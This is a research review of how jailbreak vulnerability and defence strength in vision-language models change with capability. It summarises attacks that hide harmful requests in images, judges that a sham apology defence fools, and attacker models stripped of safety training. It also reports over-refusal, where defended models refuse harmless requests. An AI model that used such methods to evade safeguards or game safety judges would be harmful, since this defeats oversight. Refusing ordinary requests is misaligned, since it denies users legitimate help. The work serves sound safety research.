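# How jailbreak vulnerability and defence strength change with capability in vision-language models

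## Vision-language models, jailbreaks, defences and how each is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers also call these models multimodal large language models (MLLMs), large vision-language models (LVLMs) or vision large language models (VLLMs). People use them to read documents, describe photographs, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse.

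VLMs have become much more capable since 2023, and researchers disagree about how this affects their safety. A more capable model might recognise harmful requests more reliably, but it might also read instructions in an image that a weaker model would miss, and carry them out more competently. The same defence can also work well on one model and poorly on another. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure safety.

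### How the models are built, and why text safety may not carry over

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a series of vectors. A connector, often a small projection layer, converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the image and words as one sequence and writes the answer. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) point out in *FigStep* that the language model is usually an existing one that had safety training before the encoder was attached. Designs differ in how much of the system the visual training changes. It updated both the connector and the language model in LLaVA, a widely studied family of open models, but only the connector in MiniGPT-4.

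The inherited safety training consisted of text, and there are two main explanations of why it may fail once images arrive.

One possible explanation is that visual training weakens the language model's safety training. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) sent the same harmful requests, as text only, to several VLMs and to the language models inside them. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the plain requests, whereas MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, complied with 19%. The rise was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 3.3% for its underlying language model to 6.5%. Some of the visual training data contained harmful material, but retraining LLaVA without it only lowered the rate to 5.8%.

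The other explanation is that the safety training survives but images fail to trigger it. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images of guns, blood, pornography and similar content, generated a caption for each, and asked three VLMs to describe either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat, an early model from Alibaba, refused 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun pictures. Its underlying language model refused 86.4% of the same captions, so visual training had not weakened its refusals on text. The researchers traced refusals to particular layers of the network, where apologetic words start to become more likely, and found that at those layers an image's internal representation is some distance from that of text with the same meaning. The test is loose, since describing a picture of a cigarette,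 for example, does little harm, and the three models were small and had no dedicated safety training on images. The study shows that refusal does not transfer to images by itself, but it did not test whether a VLM can learn to refuse them.

Other work supports this second account. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that adding an image shifts the model's representations away from the text-only ones used in its safety training. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger gap between image and text representations tend to be less safe, and that the gap is already present after pretraining. This is a correlation, and models with a large gap may differ in other ways. Both explanations can be true of the same model, but forgetting cannot be the cause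 in a system like MiniGPT-4, where visual training leaves the language model unchanged.

A model may recognise a hazard without taking it into account in its decision. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, made pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red, and asked three models what the image showed and whether a requested action was safe. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it answered the question about the image correctly. The researchers copied internal states from one run to the other and found that the information about the hazard did not pass from the image to the text that followed. Newer and smaller models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, form their verdicts by the same route. Better image recognition alone would therefore not fix most of these failures.

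### Kinds of visual jailbreak

Some attacks put a harmful request in an image as text. Others use adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes that are computed to alter the model's output and that people hardly notice. Still others pair an innocent-looking question with an image whose context makes the question harmful.

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open and proprietary models, separately varying the wording of a request, its accompanying image and the form of the instruction. Requests in plain text succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the same requests rendered as images, so the image is not always the weak point. A blank image raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points over no image, whereas images with relevant context raised it by 8 to 13. Success rates varied far more between models, from an average of 2.2% on OpenAI's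 GPT-5 to 78.4% on GLM-4.6V, from the Chinese company Zhipu. *Reading Scene States* (2026) reports an average success rate of 59.4% across eight models on a separate benchmark, whose scene images carry the context of the request.

### Families of defence

Safety fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of how to treat harmful requests. Zong and colleagues assembled a set of about 3,000 instructions with example answers, attached to 2,000 images. Each harmless image comes with one acceptable and one unacceptable instruction, so the model has to attend to the instruction and cannot simply learn which images to refuse. Developers can mix such data into the original visual training or train on it afterwards.

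A protective system prompt is a standing instruction that accompanies the user's input and does not change the model's weights. AdaShield is a much-tested example. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes it as a prompt that tells the model to inspect both the image and the request, refuse if it finds harmful content, and otherwise answer as usual.

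A guard model is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it finds harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, classifies text and images together. GuardReasoner-VL also writes out its reasoning, and its training set has 123,000 samples according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Two other families of defence are robust vision encoders and reasoning before answering. Developers train robust vision encoders on perturbed images so that small pixel changes affect them less. A model that reasons before answering uses extra inference-time compute (computation while answering) to write an analysis of the input.

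These defences differ in when they need extra computation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of text-only models, notes that fine-tuning adds little computation after training, while many alternatives need several passes or a second model for every query. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, classify 15 VLM defences by whether they act on the input, on the output, during generation or in the model's weights. Where a defence acts affects how its strength changes as models improve. A protective prompt relies on the defended model's ability to follow it, so it should work better with a more capable model, whereas a guard model is separate and does not automatically improve when the defended model does.

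Defences can also cause over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. A system that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak but useless, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the defence affects ordinary questions. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) observed that VLMs given safety instructions refused questions they could answer correctly without those instructions. Some benchmarks now include harmless cases for this reason. In *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), half of the 1,960 image-question pairs are safe, so a model that always refuses gets only half of the pairs right. *Omni-UBench* (2026) applies a similar check to guard models.

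Defences can also reduce general usefulness. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MMJ-Bench*, ran defended models on MM-Vet, a test of general visual and language ability. JailGuard, which looks for inconsistent answers to altered copies of an input, cut Qwen-VL's score from 0.49 to 0.25. AdaShield left Qwen-VL at 0.50 but cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.31 to 0.15. A defence's effect on usefulness can therefore vary by model, which a single figure for each defence would not show.

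### Attack success rate, judges and datasets

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, under a given attack and judge, that get a harmful answer. For *N* requests,

ASR = (1/*N*) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ),

where each *s* is 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 if it does not. The judge is the rule, model or person that makes this decision. A rule-based judge usually searches for stock refusal phrases and counts an answer without them as a success for the attacker. A model-based judge reads the request and the answer and returns a verdict or a score. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and above, which leaves out warnings and general discussion.

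A yes-or-no count doesn't distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one, so Jia and colleagues score how harmful an answer is, how well it fits the request and how much detail it gives. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checks its judge against human labels, because the attack success rate depends on telling refusal, partial compliance and full compliance apart. One attack on LLaVA-1.5 had a success rate of 84% according to one judge and 50.5% according to another. Because judges can differ this much, figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

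A model can also have a low ASR because it fails to understand the input. Weng and colleagues found that InstructBLIP, an early VLM, appeared to resist harmful text in images because it just repeated the words it read. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a conditional ASR that leaves out inputs the model misunderstood. For the more recent models they tested, the correction only raises the ASR for text in images from 40.6% to 42.3%, but it could change the conclusion for older or weaker models.

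Three datasets recur throughout the literature:

- FigStep contains 500 harmful questions on 10 topics, which the attack presents as images of text.
- VLGuard is the dataset of Zong and colleagues, with the fine-tuning set described above and a test set of 558 harmless and 442 harmful images.
- MM-SafetyBench, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), pairs 1,680 questions from 13 scenarios with three images each, which makes 5,040 image-text pairs.

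The average ASR over all MM-SafetyBench scenarios understates the effect of images in those where the model often responds safely to plain text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Liu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 41% for plain-text questions and 72% with their strongest images. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 5% to 77%. It rose only from 92% to 100% for financial advice, because the model already answered nearly all of those questions without images. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) uses only 8 of the 13 scenarios because even text-only models do poorly on the other five.

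### Capability and what to plot against it

Capability here means general ability. Researchers use benchmark scores, parameter counts or training compute (the total computation used in training) as proxies for it, and these can disagree. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 scored slightly lower on MM-Vet than the 7-billion version (0.20 against 0.23), and its average ASR was higher, about 52% against about 40%. The more capable model is therefore easier to jailbreak if capability is measured by parameter count, but harder if it is measured by MM-Vet score. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the same ambiguity can affect a larger sample. Training compute allows comparison between model families, though the developers of closed models seldom publish it.

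Three quantities are plotted against the chosen proxy for capability. The first is the undefended ASR, the success rate of an attack on the model as released. The second is the defended ASR, the success rate of the same attack after someone adds a defence. The third is attacker strength, which includes access to the model's weights, the number of attempts and the capability of any AI model that helps construct the attack. Defence strength is the gap between the undefended and defended ASR, and joint scaling is how vulnerability and defence strength change together as capability rises.

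Most benchmarks hold attacker strength fixed by running the same attacks on every model. This isolates the effect of the target model, but real attackers' tools also improve. The ASR of undefended models could fall with capability under a fixed attack, yet stay level or rise if the attacking model improved as quickly as the target. Some studies therefore plot attack success against the capability gap, which is the difference in measured capability between the attacking model and the target.

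### Three measures of defence strength

"How far a defence lowers the ASR" can mean at least three things, and the ranking of two models can depend on which meaning is used. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ASR | 80% | 30% |
| Defended ASR | 20% | 5% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 60 | 25 |
| Reduction in proportion | 75% | 83% |
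| Reduction in log-odds | 2.77 | 2.10 |

In percentage points, the defence lowers the attack success rate by 60 on A (from 80% to 20%) and by 25 on B (from 30% to 5%), which is the number of harmful answers prevented per hundred attempts. As a proportion of formerly successful attacks, it stops 75% on A and 83% on B. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*). The defence reduces the odds on A from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, and on B from 3:7 to 1:19, a factor of about 8.1. These are reductions of 2.77 and 2.10 in log-odds. If B is the more capable model, the defence therefore works better on the more capable model when measured by proportion, but worse when measured in points or log-odds.

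Model B could never have gained 60 points, because it had only 30 to lose. A more vulnerable model has more room to improve, and so a correlation between vulnerability and defence gain is partly arithmetic. Write *U* for the undefended ASR and *D* for the defended ASR, so that the gain in points is *U* − *D*. Then

Cov(*U*, *U* − *D*) = Var(*U*) − Cov(*U*, *D*).

If the defended rates are uncorrelated with the undefended rates, the last term is zero and the correlation is positive whatever the defence does. If the defence removes 75% of successes from every model, the correlation is perfect, even though the proportional reduction is the same for every model. Random error also pushes the correlation up, because an undefended rate that is too high by chance inflates the gain. With 200 test questions and a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 3.5 percentage points.

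When Weng and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of LLaVA on VLGuard, the success rate of attacks using text in images fell from 50.5% to zero on LLaVA-1.5 and from 26.5% to zero on LLaVA-1.6, the largest reduction possible for each. The older model's reduction was almost twice as large in percentage points, but the proportional reduction was the same for both. The change in log-odds can't be compared directly because log-odds have no finite value at zero. Analysts can get a finite number by adding half a success and half a failure to each count, but its size then depends on how many questions the test contained.

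Plotting the defended rate against the undefended one avoids the shared term. A slope of 1 means that the defence lowers every model's rate by the same number of points, and a slope of 0 means that every model ends at about the same rate, whatever its undefended rate.

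## The view that these models are both easy to attack and easy to defend

By 2024, simple attacks succeeded against most open VLMs, and simple defences stopped nearly all of the same attacks. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, call this a paradox because models that are so easy to attack should be harder to defend. They suggest that the models are vulnerable because images interfere with the language model's ability to separate safe from unsafe requests. They think the defences appear strong because they also refuse many harmless requests, and because the usual judges are too unreliable to show whether a defence works.

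### The attack and defence results

Guo and colleagues measured attack success rates on six open VLMs using FigStep, VLGuard, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe, which pairs 3,000 harmful instructions with ordinary photographs.

| Model | Release | VLGuard | VLSafe | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Dec 2023 | 88.6% | 58.3% | 65.6% | 86.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Dec 2023 | 81.7% | 58.5% | 53.2% | 83.3% |
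| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | Jan 2024 | 75.0% | 15.4% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | May 2024 | 79.6% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 62.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | Jul 2024 | 74.6% | 25.4% | 45.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Aug 2024 | 69.8% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 68.6% |

All six models are vulnerable, but the later ones are less so. The FigStep rate falls with every row of the table. The VLSafe rate doesn't follow this pattern, and is three times as high on the LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3 as on the slightly older one built on Mistral. Release date is also a poor proxy for capability, since the models differ in their language models and training. Only the two LLaVA-1.5 models allow a comparison of sizes within a family. The larger one has a lower rate on three datasets and about the same rate on VLSafe.

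The defence results come from the papers that introduced the defences. Fine-tuning on VLGuard lowered the FigStep success rate from 90.4% to zero on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 93.6% to zero on MiniGPT-v2. The protective prompt AdaShield lowered the rate from 85.2% to zero on CogVLM, another early open model, and from 70.5% to 10.5% on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

The undefended rates in these papers differ from those that Guo and colleagues measured. For LLaVA-1.5-13B on FigStep, Guo and colleagues measured 53.2%, while the AdaShield paper reports 70.5% and the VLGuard paper 92.9%. The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 is safer than the smaller version in one set of results and slightly less safe in another. Jia and colleagues, whose judge also requires a reasonably detailed answer, measured just 15.5% on LLaVA-1.5, and VLGuard fine-tuning cut this to zero too. The papers agree fairly well on the rates for defended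 models but much less on the undefended rates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain even for the most heavily studied models.

### Whether images blur safe and unsafe requests

Guo and colleagues argue that visual training does not make the language model forget its safety training. They took safe and unsafe instructions from VLGuard and recorded the last-layer representations in three LLaVA models and in the language models they were built on. They then plotted these representations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar points close together. In the original language models, safe and unsafe instructions formed clearly separate groups. In the VLMs, the groups were still mostly separate when the input was text alone, but they overlapped when it included images.

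This evidence is weaker than it looks, and *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (NeurIPS 2025) calls its explanation tentative. For text-only inputs, the researchers averaged the model's representations of the words, but for inputs with an image, they averaged the representations of the words and the image together. LLaVA-1.5 turns one image into almost 580 vectors, far more than a short request needs. If the image comes before the request, those vectors are the same for a safe and an unsafe request about that image, because the model processes its input from left to right. Including them would bring the averages for safe and unsafe requests closer together, even if the model could tell the requests apart when it began to answer.

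They also examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Given a harmless request, LLaVA attended more to harmful images than to safe ones. Its attention to a given image was almost the same whether the request was safe or unsafe. This suggests that an image's content affects processing, but it does not establish that the extra attention causes unsafe answers.

A behavioural experiment tests the explanation more directly. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones to 17 open VLMs, with and without a plain white image. Five of the models have a reasoning mode, which the researchers tested both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well a model distinguishes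 two kinds of request from how readily it refuses either kind. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The separation *d*′ is higher when the model distinguishes the two kinds better, and the threshold *c* is higher when it refuses less. If images blurred the distinction, *d*′ would fall.

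On a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B without VLGuard's safety examples, the blank image cut refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%, and refusals of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%. The separation stayed at about 1.1, so the model distinguished the requests as well as before but refused much less often. Across all 22 settings, the image clearly moved the threshold in 17, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Separation fell in 8 settings, rose in 3 and did not clearly change in 11. Pixtral-12B, for example, fits the blurring account, since its refusals of harmful requests halved while those of harmless requests hardly changed.

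Guo and colleagues were therefore right that the mere presence of an image can matter. In most models, though, it affects the tendency to refuse more than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it often makes the model more cautious. The experiment used a blank image, which contains no harm to recognise, so it did not test hazards that appear only in the picture.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten recent VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters and concluded instead that refusal depends mainly on the text. Half of the models refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests whatever image came with them. Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect. The choice of requests accounts for much of the disagreement, because an image can have little visible effect on requests that a model already refuses nearly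 every time. In Zhang and colleagues' own data, the blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests only from 96.9% to 98.5%, but its refusals of harmless ones from 50.3% to 77.6%.

Li and colleagues found that refusal of harmful text depends on an average of 88 neurons in the models. Setting these neurons to their usual values for safe requests lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search found zero to nine neurons for harmful images, and suppressing them had no consistent effect. Recent models thus still have a compact mechanism for refusing harmful text, but nothing equally compact for images. This fits better with the view that image inputs bypass safety training than with the view that visual training erases it.

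### Over-refusal as a cost of defence

Guo and colleagues tested how defended models treat innocent users by asking the models to describe the harmless images in VLGuard. They also asked the models MM-SafetyBench questions without the original images, using versions from which the dataset's creators had removed the harmful content. The table gives the rise in refusals, in percentage points, after each defence.

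| Defence | Model | Harmless images | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard fine-tuning | LLaVA-1.5-7B | +79.0 | +26.4 |
| VLGuard fine-tuning | LLaVA-1.5-13B | +55.9 | +15.9 |
| AdaShield prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | +86.9 | +36.6 |
| AdaShield prompt | LLaVA-1.5-13B | +97.0 | +21.7 |
| AdaShield prompt | InternVL2-8B | +60.8 | +26.3 |
| AdaShield prompt | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | +65.2 | +91.8 |

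With the protective prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B refused to describe almost every harmless picture. The text results are harder to interpret, because some questions make no sense without their image and several models declined most of them even before the defence was added. The effect of size depends on the defence. After fine-tuning, the larger LLaVA over-refused less than the smaller one, but with the protective prompt it over-refused more on images.

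Part of the increase could be a counting error. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that VLGuard's standard refusal detector searches for a list of phrases that includes "self-care", "positivity" and "harm reduction", all of which can occur in helpful answers, so its rates are upper bounds on the true refusal rate. But such phrases rarely belong in a description of an ordinary photograph, so they are unlikely to explain a 79-point rise.

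The results of Zhang and colleagues, who used a model as the judge, point the same way. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without VLGuard's safety examples in its training data. With a blank image attached, the model trained without the safety examples refused 29.3% of harmful requests and 4.8% of harmless ones, while the model trained with them refused 95.4% and 71.9%. On these requests, the safety training made the model refuse far more of both kinds but did not improve its ability to tell them apart, since the separation *d*′ was 1.12 without the safety examples and 1.10 with them. The defence looks excellent if judged only on harmful requests, because the share that got past refusal fell from about 71% to 5%.

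The harmless requests in this test come from OR-Bench, a collection of questions that safety-trained language models tend to refuse, so the two versions would probably differ less on everyday questions. The result still supports the main criticism by Guo and colleagues, that a defence can reach a very low attack success rate simply by moving the threshold. Only testing with harmless requests of similar difficulty can reveal this.

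### Unreliable judges and a sham defence

Guo and colleagues also compared two judges on the same answers. One was a keyword rule and the other was the guard model Llama Guard. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one reports a success. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Over six models and four datasets, the values ran from −0.31 to 0.05, and 21 of the 24 were negative.

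Judges can have a low kappa even when they usually agree. Suppose each of two judges counts 90% of answers as successful attacks. They would agree on 82% by chance. If they never picked the same answer as a failure, they would still agree on 80%, and kappa would be about −0.11. Many undefended success rates on these datasets are high, which lowers kappa in this way. The evidence for text-only models is more favourable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that a keyword rule and Llama Guard each agreed with human labels about 80% of the time, so the two must have agreed with each other on at least about 60% of answers. The values near −0.3 on MM-SafetyBench are harder to explain away. Guo and colleagues note that some of its scenarios lie outside the categories of harm that Llama Guard covers, which may be one cause.

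In their most telling experiment, they tested a defence that offers no protection, telling three VLMs to answer every question and then add an apology. On FigStep, the measured attack success rate fell to zero for all three, because the keyword rule counts any answer containing an apology as a refusal.

They then gave the same instruction to the models on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with only harmless questions. The measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%. InternVL2-8B, the best of the three at following instructions, reached exactly 100% and lost only a little accuracy, because it could follow both parts of the instruction by answering normally and then apologising. The two LLaVA models lost somewhat more accuracy, probably because the extra instruction interfered with their answers. A keyword judge can therefore rate a better instruction-follower as perfectly safe when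 it is still almost as useful as before, presumably including to someone with a harmful request. The FigStep score alone can't prove that the model still helps with harmful requests, since the instruction to apologise may have caused some real refusals.

The sham also shows how a misleading scaling result could arise. It lowered the FigStep rate by 65.6 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 50.2 on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and 45.8 on InternVL2-8B, and each drop equals the model's undefended rate. A plot of defence strength against vulnerability would therefore be a perfect straight line, and the defence would seem to help the oldest model most, although the drops reflect no protection.

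A model-based judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gao (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a study of text-only models. A classifier built for the purpose found 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65%. Gao then added a one-sentence refusal to the start of answers that each judge had correctly called harmful. This reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. The trick is much the same as the sham defence, and it worked on the chat models even though they read the whole answer. Those models were small, and larger ones may do better.

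Whether judge error matters depends on the comparison. Two other text-only studies bear on rankings of models:

- *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword rule with a model-based judge on 79 models. The two gave different success rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87.
- *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge (40% against 24%), but less often under a model-based one (36% against 64%).

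A change of judge may therefore alter the result of a comparison between two models while leaving broad trends across many models intact. Newer judges also still produce different success rates. *MultiBreak* (2026), which also tested text-only models, reports that the success rates from two recent guard models differed by about 30% for the same two targets.

Defence strength is also hard to measure because a defence changes how a model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies shifts in the attack, the model and the data as sources of error in text-only judging. If a defence causes a similar shift, the judge's errors will differ with and without the defence, and subtracting one measured rate from the other will not cancel them.

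Some recent VLM studies use much better judges. Zhang and colleagues used two large models to label almost 86,000 answers, and the two agreed on 95.3% of them, though the labels recorded only whether the model had refused. Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, checked their judge against people on 200 records and obtained a kappa of 0.89 for its decisions about the model's behaviour. The near-chance agreement that Guo and colleagues found therefore comes from particular judges and datasets, and researchers can avoid much of it.

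### Detectors that read only the text

Guo and colleagues suspected that many visual jailbreak benchmarks hardly test vision. To check, they gave the text of each request to language models that cannot see images, and counted a refusal as a detection. In a second version, they added a scenario prompt that told the models what kind of harm to look for. The table gives the share of harmful requests that two sizes of Llama 3.1 failed to detect.

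| Requests | 8B, no prompt | 70B, no prompt | 8B, scenario prompt | 70B, scenario prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 26.2% | 35.2% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| VLGuard, harmless images | 79.6% | 73.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| VLGuard, harmful images | 52.9% | 68.1% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, text images | 77.7% | 87.6% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, text with pictures | 80.1% | 85.5% | 45.9% | 50.0% |

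Without the scenario prompt, the 70B model detects attacks less well than the 8B model in four of the five rows, and also on VLSafe, where it let through 6.2% compared with the 8B model's 0.7%. With the prompt, the 70B model is better on FigStep and VLGuard but not on MM-SafetyBench. The prompt helps the larger model more in every row, in both percentage points and log-odds. On FigStep, the prompt removes 92% of the 70B model's misses and 71% of the 8B model's. This is some of the most direct evidence in the study that a defence can get stronger with model size, and it suggests that size helps mainly when the model has explicit instructions.

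These results call for caution, partly because the scenario prompt names the type of harm, which a defender would not normally know in advance. The keyword rule also distorts the scores. When the researchers added image captions to the input, Qwen2.5-14B's measured miss rate on one part of VLGuard rose from 11.1% to 79.9%, but they found that the model often declined in words that were not on the keyword list. Differences in phrasing between the two Llama models could therefore account for some of the gap between them.

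The good FigStep scores also depend on which inputs the detector checks. Guo and colleagues class both the text and the images in FigStep as harmful. But an attacker can put the harmful request in the image and keep the text neutral, and a text-only detector would then miss it.

*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related flaw in multimodal benchmarks. The text gives away the risk in the image, which the paper calls visual leakage. This helps explain an earlier finding that safety training on text alone does about as well as training on images and text together. High scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence that a model or a defence can recognise a visual hazard.

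Guo and colleagues also placed a Llama 3.1 detector in front of LLaVA-1.5, so that only requests the detector passed reached the VLM. This balanced safety and helpfulness better than fine-tuning or the protective prompt. They present the result as evidence of how easy the benchmarks are to do well on, and do not claim that the detector is a better defence.

### Whether the paradox persists in newer models

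Whether attacks are easy now depends heavily on the model. Jia and colleagues measured a FigStep success rate of 4.2% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which date from 2025. Open models from the same period were much more vulnerable. FigStep succeeded 30.9% of the time on Qwen3-VL-30B and 51.3% on GLM-4.1V, both well above the 15.5% for the older LLaVA-1.5 in the same benchmark. The downward trend in the original six models therefore does not extend to all later ones, at least under a judge that requires detailed answers. A model that resists FigStep may also still be vulnerable to other attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, an attack that requires the model to decode the request succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 15.8% for FigStep.

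The claim that these models are easy to defend holds up less well. Jia and colleagues tried 13 add-on defences against four attacks on GPT-4o, and none brought the success rates of all four below 10%. AdaShield, a prompt-based defence, cut FigStep's success rate from 9.7% to 1.3%, but the encoded attack's only from 56.6% to 37.9%. The encoded attack's drop was larger in percentage points, but it still succeeded about two-thirds as often as before. The original defence results came mostly from attacks that put text or an obvious hazard in the image, which are easy to describe in a prompt or a fine-tuning set. All of these attacks were also fixed in advance, so the results do not show how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapted to them.

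Older models began to over-refuse when researchers added a defence. Many newer models over-refuse as released, though to very different degrees. In the text-only condition of Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B refused 4.5% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests and 76.9% of the harmful ones. Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning off, refused 87.4% and 99.2% respectively. Qwen3.5-9B is safer by attack success rate alone, but it separates harmful from harmless requests less well (a *d*′ of 1.25, against 2.42 for Gemma-3-12B).

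*EviSafe* finds a similar trade-off in 11 VLMs, on ordinary and sensitive requests rather than deliberate attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the smallest share of unsafe requests, 20.7%, but Li and Liu classed 29.6% of its results as over-refusal. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision complied with 61.1% of unsafe requests. Larger models were not reliably better. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose the right level of caution slightly more often than the 235-billion-parameter version (52.8% against 51.9%).

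Harmful content in an image can make a model refuse an innocent request. When Li and colleagues paired safe questions with unrelated harmful images, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 25.4% of them, compared with 2.0% of the same kind of question without an image. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 VLMs to describe images of written instructions. Nearly all the models described harmless instructions without difficulty. When the instructions were harmful, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. Ren and colleagues looked for answers that described the image, warned about its content and left out the dangerous details, which they consider better than refusing or transcribing the text in full. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this 12.9% of the time. The larger GPT-5 did it 2.2% of the time, mostly because it described the harmful text without a suitable warning.

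## The view that more capable models are harder to jailbreak

Some researchers expect jailbreaks to become harder as models improve, because it takes intelligence to see through a disguised request. The most detailed evidence for this comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, in which Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models of varying ability try to jailbreak one another. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The tests used only text, so they don't show whether the same pattern holds for images.

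### The argument for capability as protection

Many jailbreaks work by deception. An attacker might present a harmful request as fiction, make an emotional appeal, or spread the request over several innocent-looking questions. The target fails if it misidentifies the purpose of the request, or if it identifies the purpose but doesn't apply its rules to an unusual case. A more capable model should make both mistakes less often, and a less capable attacker should find it hard to fool. If so, the success of a jailbreak should depend on the difference in ability between attacker and target, not just on the target's own ability.

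Some results on VLMs and their benchmarks fit this view. The FigStep attack rarely succeeds on GPT-5. When Guo and colleagues told two text-only detectors what kind of harm to look for, the larger one improved more.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how safety benchmarks relate to general ability, sets out arguments on both sides. One is that a superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks, so greater intelligence should eventually solve the problem. The opposing arguments are that optical illusions fool even intelligent people and that attackers become more capable along with defenders. The paper describes such arguments as a poor guide to how models behave and recommends measuring that behaviour.

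### How the capability-gap study worked

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The attackers were 22 open models. Safety-trained models tend to refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, which changed their scores on the main capability test by at most 4 percentage points. The 29 targets were the same 22 models in their original form, plus seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

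Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The researchers used four published attack methods, in which a model writes disguised versions of a request and, in most cases, revises them after reading the target's replies. A separate classifier judged every reply. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the result of the best method for each pair of attacker and target. This scoring produces much higher success rates than a single attempt would. For example, if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 25 would work with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

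Every target also received the same protective system prompt, which came from Llama 2, so the results are attack success rates against defended models. A more capable target may do better partly because it follows this prompt more reliably, and the study can't separate that effect from an ability to resist attacks without the prompt.

### The capability gap and the fitted curve

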